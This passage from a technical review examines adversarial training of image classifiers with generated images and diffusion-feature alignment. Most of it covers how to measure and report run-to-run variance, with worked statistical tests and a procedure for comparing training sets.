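Generated images slightly reduced the number of components needed for clean accuracy, while DRA tripled it. A second test used sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct a network's features from a few active components. Generated images and DRA both made the features easier to reconstruct, but only DRA made the active components point in more varied directions.

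This supports the view that generated images lead to a more compact representation and diffusion features to a more varied one. But the change from 14 to 11 is small, and the team doesn't report how much these counts vary between runs. The counts also don't show that a more varied representation causes the higher accuracy.

### Other sources of features

Huang and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier with the diffusion model's architecture on equally noisy images, then used its features as the alignment target instead of the diffusion model's. With this target, a WRN-28-10 trained with one million generated images reached 62.6% robust accuracy, below the 63.4% it reached without any alignment. The noisy inputs alone therefore don't explain the benefit of diffusion features.

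On ImageNet, the researchers tried features from the pretrained models DINOv3, MAE and CLIP. Training collapsed within a few epochs each time, even after they lowered λ from 1.2 to 0.1. DINOv3 works well as a starting point for a robust classifier, but not as a target during training. The researchers suspect that these models' features change too much under perturbation because the models never learned to remove noise, but they didn't test this separately.

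Stable Diffusion 1.5, a general text-to-image model, worked as a target on CIFAR-10 without further training, but it raised ℓ∞ robust accuracy by only about a quarter of a point, compared with 0.7 points for the diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 itself. Adversarially training the diffusion model's own encoder as a classifier reached 55.8% robust accuracy, compared with 57.7% for DRA, and each epoch took 35% longer.

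Diffusion features can also contain much that is unrelated to the class. In *Canonical Latent Representations in Conditional Diffusion Models*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to imitate diffusion features without adversarial training. On ImageNet, imitating unfiltered features barely changed a ResNet-50's accuracy under PGD, from 15.6% to 15.7%. After they removed the directions that change only parts of a picture unrelated to its class, such as the angler behind a fish, accuracy rose to 21.9%. Most of this gain came from other parts of the method, since a version that used ordinary class-guided images instead of filtered ones reached 20.8%. The attacks must have been mild, because an ordinary CIFAR-10 network in the same study kept 33% accuracy under PGD, and it would have almost none against perturbations of 8/255.

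### Specialised image sets

The closest evidence for medical and industrial pictures comes from ordinary training and is less favourable to generated images. *Limitations of Synthetic Data Generation in Specialized Data-Scarce Domains* (2026) tested several kinds of generator on medical triage images and on a larger set of robotic welding images. Generated images didn't consistently do better than AugMix, which blends several altered copies of an existing image. Even generated images that closely matched the real ones and showed the right class tended to be easier to classify, so the classifier learned little from them about difficult cases. This result may not carry over to robust accuracy, because adversarial training on CIFAR-10 benefits from generated images even though they may be easier than real ones.

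In *Diffusion-Based Native Adversarial Synthesis for Enhanced Medical Segmentation Generalization*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied how to make generated images harder for segmentation, the task of outlining an organ or lesion. They measured performance on new data rather than under attack. Difficult images that the diffusion model could plausibly produce by itself gave consistent gains, but images made difficult with attack-like perturbations did not.

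Work on adversarial training in these fields has concentrated on augmentation. In *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification*, Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2025) combined adversarial training with augmentation on mammograms, X-rays and ultrasound images. They report high clean accuracy and better robustness than six other methods, including each technique alone. *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Hyperspectral Image* (2025) deals with images that record many wavelengths of light at each pixel. No single type of augmentation was enough to improve both clean and robust accuracy, but both rose as the training used a wider range of types.

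## Repeating runs and comparing datasets

Two networks trained on the same images with the same settings rarely reach the same accuracy. A gain from a new training set is convincing only if it exceeds this variation. The variation matters a great deal when judging the gains from guiding the generator or selecting images, which are usually less than one point, though it hardly matters for the 9-point gain from the first million generated images on CIFAR-10.

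### What can vary

A measured accuracy depends on many choices that are random or arbitrary:

- the initial weights
- the order of the training images and their random crops and flips
- the random starting points of the attack, in training and in testing
- the checkpoint that the researcher tests
- the source model, if the training set contains stored perturbations
- the training of the generator, if the set contains generated images
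- the particular images sampled from that generator

A seed is the number that starts a program's random number generator. The spread in a typical "three seeds" result reflects variation from the first three items on the list, with the others kept fixed. If a network starts from pretrained weights, the spread reflects even less, because only the newly added layers start at random. In the CIFAR experiments of Huang and colleagues, the runs with generated images used sets that Wang and colleagues had released, so the reported spread doesn't include the effect of generating a different set. Many of the baselines are single results from earlier papers or released networks, with no spread.

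The attack used for testing adds little variation. Croce and colleagues ran AutoAttack with four seeds on each of four networks and found very small fluctuations. Software versions can add as much variation. One network's clean accuracy on 5,000 ImageNet images changed by up to 0.16 points, or eight images, between different versions of the same libraries.

The choice of checkpoint matters much more because of robust overfitting. Wu, Wang and Chen (2023), in *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with PGD. Its robust accuracy was 48.8% at the best checkpoint and 43.2% at the end of training.

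Results can also depend on which generator produced the stored perturbations. *Beyond ImageNet Attack* (2022) describes a network that learns to generate perturbations against a fixed classifier. When the researchers retrained this network with different seeds, the accuracy of the attacked models ranged from 56.8% to 57.4% on CIFAR-10, but from 57.4% to 62.0% on photographs of aircraft.

Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, compared the sources of variation in five tasks with ordinary training, including CIFAR-10. They varied one source at a time, 200 times each. Resampling the data had the largest effect. Changing the initial weights generally caused less than half as much variance. Changing the order of the images and repeating the search for good training settings each had about the same effect as changing the weights.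 Repeating training with the usual three seeds therefore doesn't measure the largest source of variation.

### Measured spreads

The table gives standard deviations across runs, in percentage points. ADR, the method of Wu and colleagues, replaces each hard label with a softer one based on a running average of the network. *Long-Tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation* (Cho, Lee and Kim, 2025) uses a version of CIFAR-100 in which the largest class has ten times as many images as the smallest. *Robustifying ℓ∞ Adversarial Training to the Union of Perturbation Models* (2021) tests SNAP, a method meant to protect a network against attacks in several norms. The results of Huang and colleagues include one network trained with DRA, their method of aligning features with a diffusion model.

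| Network and training | Runs | Clean | Robust, ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, PGD training | 5 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, PGD training with ADR | 5 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, PGD training with SNAP | 4 | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| ResNet-18, long-tailed CIFAR-100 | 5 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| WRN-28-10, CIFAR-10, 1 million generated images and DRA | 3 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| ConvNeXt-B, ImageNet, no generated images | 3 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
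| ConvNeXt-B, ImageNet, 4 million generated images | 3 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Most of the spreads are between 0.1 and 0.5 points, but they differ too much between recipes to use one study's spread for another. The attacks also differ. Huang and colleagues used AutoAttack, while Wu and colleagues and Cho and colleagues used PGD for their repeated runs.

Accuracy on a group of classes can vary more between runs than accuracy over all classes. On the ten smallest classes of the long-tailed dataset, the standard deviation of clean accuracy was 0.68 points, compared with 0.27 over all 100 classes. This is probably because the ten classes have only 1,000 test images in total, so each image that changes from right to wrong counts ten times as much. Under PGD, however, the standard deviation on the ten classes was only 0.11 points.

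A standard deviation calculated from a few runs is very uncertain. If results follow a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation is about 0.5 to 6 times the measured value with three runs, and 0.7 to 1.8 times with ten. Generated images seem to make training more consistent in the ConvNeXt-B results, but three runs per setting are too few to establish this.

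Wu and colleagues calculated the standard deviation by dividing the sum of squared deviations by the number of runs, 5. Dividing by 4, which is standard for a sample, gives 0.20 instead of 0.18. With three runs, the same error would make the standard deviation 18% smaller.

### Certified robustness across ten seeds

Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, found a far larger spread. They trained ten small ResNets on MNIST that differed only in their seeds, stopping each one at 99.4% clean accuracy. They then used a verifier, a program that tries to prove that no perturbation within a given budget can change a prediction. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.007, it succeeded for 54.3% of the test images on average, with a standard deviation of 28.8 points across seeds (28.9 in their table). The standard deviation of clean accuracy was only 0.06 points.

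This result measures something different from the spreads in the table. Adversarial training directly controls how far a network's decision boundaries lie from the images. The ten networks had ordinary training, which doesn't reward robustness, so two networks can fit the images equally well and still differ greatly in this distance.

Certified accuracy counts only the images that the verifier proved robust within five minutes each. An image without a proof may still be robust, so certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy. AutoAttack gives an upper bound because it counts every image on which its attacks fail.

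The choice of budget makes the spread look especially large. Average certified accuracy fell from 81.6% at a budget of 0.006 to 22.3% at 0.008, so a network that is only slightly less robust than another can score much lower at 0.007.

The verifier checked only 100 images, but the choice of images doesn't explain the spread in the MNIST networks' scores. When Le and Cao split the images into two halves, the networks' scores on the two halves had a correlation of 0.99 at this budget. On a second dataset, pictures of the surface of Mars with and without frost, the standard deviation was between 5 and 12 points, and the correlation was as low as 0.31.

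Le and Cao compare these spreads with the gains of 2 to 10 points in eleven papers on certified robustness, and conclude that such gains are probably unconvincing. But those papers test methods meant to improve certified robustness, and networks trained for that purpose can vary much less. In the experiments of Carmon and colleagues, guaranteed accuracy varied by about half a point either way over three runs. Papers should report the spread, as Le and Cao argue, but their figure of 28.8 points is not a reasonable estimate of it for other training methods.

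### Sampling error on the test set

The test images are also a sample. If a classifier is right on a share p of all images of the relevant kind, its measured accuracy on n of them has a standard error of

√( p(1 − p) / n ).

The standard error for 67% robust accuracy on 10,000 images is √(0.67 × 0.33 / 10,000) = 0.0047, or 0.47 points, so the 95% interval is about 0.9 points either way. For 54% accuracy on ImageNet, the standard error is 0.7 points with 5,000 images and 1.6 points with 1,000. Bouthillier and colleagues resampled the data in three classification tasks and found that the spread they measured agreed well with this formula.

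The sampling error is larger than many of the spreads between runs, which can happen because all the runs use the same test images. If those images happen to be easy, every run scores higher, and the spread between runs doesn't show it. A result of 63.35 ± 0.12% is therefore a much better guide to how another run would do on the same 10,000 images than to accuracy on new photographs.

Using the same images also makes comparisons sharper. Suppose that network A classifies 67% of 10,000 attacked images correctly and network B 68%. If each had its own test set, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.66 points, and a 1-point gap could easily be chance. With a shared test set, only the images on which they disagree matter. If 300 images are right only for A and 400 only for B, the standard error is

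√( 300 + 400 − (400 − 300)² / 10,000 ) / 10,000 = 0.0026,

or 0.26 points. The gap is now almost four standard errors. McNemar's test uses the same two counts.

This calculation needs the result for every image, which papers rarely publish. It also compares only two particular networks. Another network trained like A, but with a different seed, might do as well as B. Comparing two training sets therefore requires training several networks on each.

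### Welch's test on the ImageNet results

Welch's test compares the averages of two groups of runs without assuming that both groups have the same spread. For averages m₁ and m₂, standard deviations s₁ and s₂, and n₁ and n₂ runs, it uses

t = (m₂ − m₁) / √( s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂ ).

The ± in a table can be a standard deviation, a standard error (the standard deviation divided by √n) or half the range, and a reader has to find out which before using the formula. Papers' labels for it aren't always reliable. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) gives values of 0.2 to 0.7 for three runs, labelled as variances in a table caption and as standard deviations in the text. Huang and colleagues state in their paper's checklist that they report the mean and standard deviation over three runs.

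Their ConvNeXt-B had 49.40 ± 0.44% robust accuracy on ImageNet without generated images and 54.34 ± 0.09% with them. The difference is 4.94 points, with a standard error of √(0.44²/3 + 0.09²/3) = 0.26, which gives t = 19.1.

How unusual this is depends on the degrees of freedom, which reflect how well the data determine the spread. Welch's formula for them is

(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)² / [ (s₁²/n₁)²/(n₁ − 1) + (s₂²/n₂)²/(n₂ − 1) ],

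which is only 2.2 in this case, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from three runs. The two-sided p-value is about 0.002. The 95% interval for the gain runs from 3.9 to 6.0 points, so the gain is clearly real for this set of images, but its size is uncertain by about a point. If the ± values had been standard errors, the interval would have been 3.1 to 6.7 points.

The same test is less decisive for the ViT-B/16 under the ℓ2 attack, where accuracy fell from 53.26 ± 0.23% to 50.75 ± 1.03% with generated images. The difference of 2.5 points has a standard error of 0.61, which gives t = 4.1, again with 2.2 degrees of freedom. The p-value is just under 0.05, and the interval runs from 0.1 to 4.9 points, so the true loss could be almost zero or about twice the measured loss.

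With so few runs, these p-values depend heavily on the assumption that results follow a normal distribution. A test that uses only the ranking of the runs avoids this assumption but can't reach the usual 5% threshold with three runs per group. Chance alone would rank all three runs of one group above all three of the other in 2 of 20 equally likely arrangements, or 10% of the time. With five runs per group, the figure is 2 in 252, or 0.8%.

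Bouthillier and colleagues propose a more practical measure, the probability that one method beats the other in a single run. For ConvNeXt-B with and without generated images, this probability is practically 100%. It is lower when the difference is smaller. When Huang and colleagues halved the noise that DRA adds to the images for the diffusion model, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 64.30 ± 0.21% instead of 64.09 ± 0.04%. If the results are normally distributed, the version with less noise would win a single comparison about 84% of the time.

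### Pairing the seeds

Researchers can pair runs as they pair test images. They train one network on each dataset with seed 1, then one on each with seed 2, and analyse the differences between networks that share a seed. This helps if some seeds give better results on both datasets. Wu and colleagues published all five of their CIFAR-10 runs, so we can compare paired and unpaired analyses. The table shows robust accuracy under 100-step PGD.

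| Run | PGD training | With ADR | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.80% | 55.13% | 2.33 |
| 2 | 52.28% | 54.88% | 2.60 |
| 3 | 52.74% | 54.92% | 2.18 |
| 4 | 52.55% | 54.91% | 2.36 |
| 5 | 52.63% | 54.73% | 2.10 |

The average difference is 2.31 points, with a 95% interval of ±0.26 points from Welch's test, which treats the runs as unpaired. If the two runs in each row share a seed, which the paper doesn't state, a paired test gives ±0.24 points. Pairing narrows the interval only slightly in this example, but it requires no extra runs.

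The table also shows why a single run can be misleading. Run 1 was the most robust of the five for both methods, and its clean accuracies match those in the paper's main results, so those results probably come from that run. On average, the best of five runs is 1.2 standard deviations above the mean. Both methods benefited here, so the difference between them was hardly affected, but comparing one method's best run with another's average would be unfair.

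In *A Controlled Benchmark of Quantum-Latent GAN Augmentation for Brain MRI*, Haider and Figini (2026) used paired seeds to compare three training sets for classifiers: real brain scans alone, real scans plus images from an ordinary GAN, and real scans plus images from a GAN with a simulated quantum circuit. They used ordinary training and ran eight seeds for each training set at each of four amounts of real data.

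With a quarter of the real data, accuracy was 90.4 ± 1.4% with the ordinary GAN and 91.7 ± 0.6% with the quantum one (paired test, p = 0.062). This was one of twelve comparisons, and making more comparisons raises the probability that at least one will look significant by chance. The Holm correction accounts for this by multiplying the smallest p-value by the number of comparisons, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. It raised 0.062 to 0.68, and none of the twelve differences was significant.

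### Regenerating the dataset

If a study generates one set of images and trains ten networks on it, any luck in that set affects all ten. A simple model separates the two kinds of variation. Let the accuracy of run j on generated dataset k be

accuracy = μ + Dₖ + Tₖⱼ,

where μ is the average over all the datasets that the method could have produced, Dₖ is the effect of dataset k, and Tₖⱼ is the effect of the training seed. Their variances are σ²_data and σ²_train. With K datasets and M seeds on each, the variance of the overall average is

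σ²_data/K + σ²_train/(KM).

All M runs on a dataset share the same Dₖ, so averaging the runs leaves Dₖ unchanged. Only adding new datasets reduces the first term. The table shows the standard error of the average if both standard deviations are 0.2 points, a value chosen only for illustration.

| Datasets (K) | Seeds per dataset (M) | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 0.23 |
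| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 2 | 10 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 0.09 |

Three runs on three datasets give a more precise average than a hundred runs on one. A researcher with ten runs on one dataset would also underestimate the error. The runs would have a spread of about 0.2 points, so the researcher would calculate a standard error of 0.2/√10, or 0.06, but the true standard error is 0.21.

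Estimating the two variances separately requires at least two datasets and two seeds on each. The variance across seeds within each dataset estimates σ²_train. The variance of the dataset averages estimates σ²_data + σ²_train/M, where M is the number of seeds per dataset, so subtracting σ²_train/M leaves σ²_data. Suppose three datasets with two seeds each give robust accuracies of 63.1% and 63.3%, 63.5% and 63.7%, and 62.8% and 63.0%. The variance within each pair is 0.02, and the variance of the three averages is 0.123. The estimate for σ²_data is therefore 0.123 − 0.02/2 = 0.113. The standard deviation is 0.34 points from the datasets and 0.14 points from training.

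σ²_data matters most in comparisons between generators, sampling methods or selection rules, because each side has its own images. It largely cancels when two training methods use the same set, as in the CIFAR tests of DRA, and it is irrelevant to a claim about one released set of images.

A few studies outside adversarial training have regenerated their data. In their main experiment, Haider and Figini generated each set of images once and reused it for all eight classifier seeds. They then retrained the generators with three seeds and kept the classifier's seed fixed. Accuracy varied by at most 2.3 points with 5% of the real data and 1.0 point with 10%. If these figures are the gap between the best and worst of three runs, they correspond to standard deviations of about 1.4 and 0.6 points. The standard deviations across classifier seeds were 1.1 to 1.5 points with 5% of the data and 1.0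 to 1.4 points with 10%. With 5% of the data, retraining the generator therefore mattered about as much as retraining the classifier.

These GANs are a poor guide to modern diffusion models because, with so little data, they produced nearly identical images. Haider and Figini assume that the variation would be smaller with more data but didn't test this. *Reimagining Synthetic Tabular Data Generation through Data-Centric AI* (2023) provides some support, though it used tabular data instead of images. The best generators it tested, including a diffusion model, generally varied less across seeds than weaker ones.

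Robust accuracy should also vary less between runs when there are more images. In a simulation by Ouyang and colleagues with two-dimensional data, the standard deviation of robust accuracy fell from 2.8 points with 10 real training examples to 1.0 with 100, close to the factor of √10 that sampling theory predicts. Chance differences in which images the generator produces should therefore have little effect in a set of a million. But a flaw in the generator affects all of its images, and sampling more of them doesn't remove it. Measuring how much such flaws vary requires retraining the generator.

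Drawing new images from an existing generator requires less computation than retraining it. *CLUE* (2025), which presents a text-to-image method, describes ten separate datasets of 27,000 images, each drawn with its own seed. To include both steps, a study can train G generators, draw K datasets from each and train M classifiers on each dataset. The variance of the average is then

σ²_generator/G + σ²_images/(GK) + σ²_train/(GKM).

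Using many generators doesn't remove an error that they all share. *A Bias-Variance Decomposition for Ensembles over Multiple Synthetic Datasets* (2024) shows this for ensembles of models trained on separate generated datasets. The number of datasets affects only the variance-related parts of the error, so the error from a systematic difference between generated and real data remains.

The published results on adversarial training with generated images don't include separate values for these terms. The 9-point gain from a million images is reliable, since several teams found large gains with different generators. A 0.3-point gain from a new way of guiding or selecting images could be due to chance if it was measured with only one generated set.

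Regenerating data for every run doesn't have to add many training runs. Bouthillier and colleagues found that varying as many sources of variation as possible in each run is better than varying only the initial weights. The individual results then differ more, but their average is more accurate because the runs don't share the same arbitrary choices. In their experiments, this approach came close to the ideal procedure and used 51 times less computation. The ideal procedure also repeats the search for training settings in every run.

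### A reporting procedure

The following procedure compares two training sets, A and B:

1. State whether the claim is about two stored sets of images or about two ways of making them. For the second kind of claim, generate a new pair of datasets for each run. If retraining the generators is too expensive, say that the result covers only one trained generator of each kind.
2. Choose the number of runs from the smallest gain worth detecting. If the standard deviation is 0.2 points, the 95% interval for the difference is about 0.45 points either way with three runs per dataset, 0.3 with five and 0.2 with ten.
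3. Pair the seeds. Run 1 on A and run 1 on B start from the same weights and use the same random crops and flips wherever possible.
4. Use the same number of weight updates, batch size and attack steps for both. Counting epochs isn't enough if an epoch means one pass through datasets of different sizes. If one method needs additional training, give the other the same amount as a check. Cho and colleagues did this by training three competing methods for 200 epochs instead of 100, which didn't make them more robust overall.
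5. Spend equal effort on tuning the settings for A and B, and don't use the test images for it.
6. Fix the checkpoint rule before training. Either test the last checkpoint of every run, or test the one with the highest robust accuracy on a held-out set of real images. For Wu and colleagues' PGD training, using different rules for the two datasets would have created a difference of 5.6 points.
7. Test all the networks on the same images with the same attack and software versions, and save the result for each image.
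8. Publish the clean and robust accuracy of every run, including failed ones, with the seed and the generated dataset it used. Give the average difference with its 95% interval, state what each ± means, and correct the p-values if there are several comparisons.
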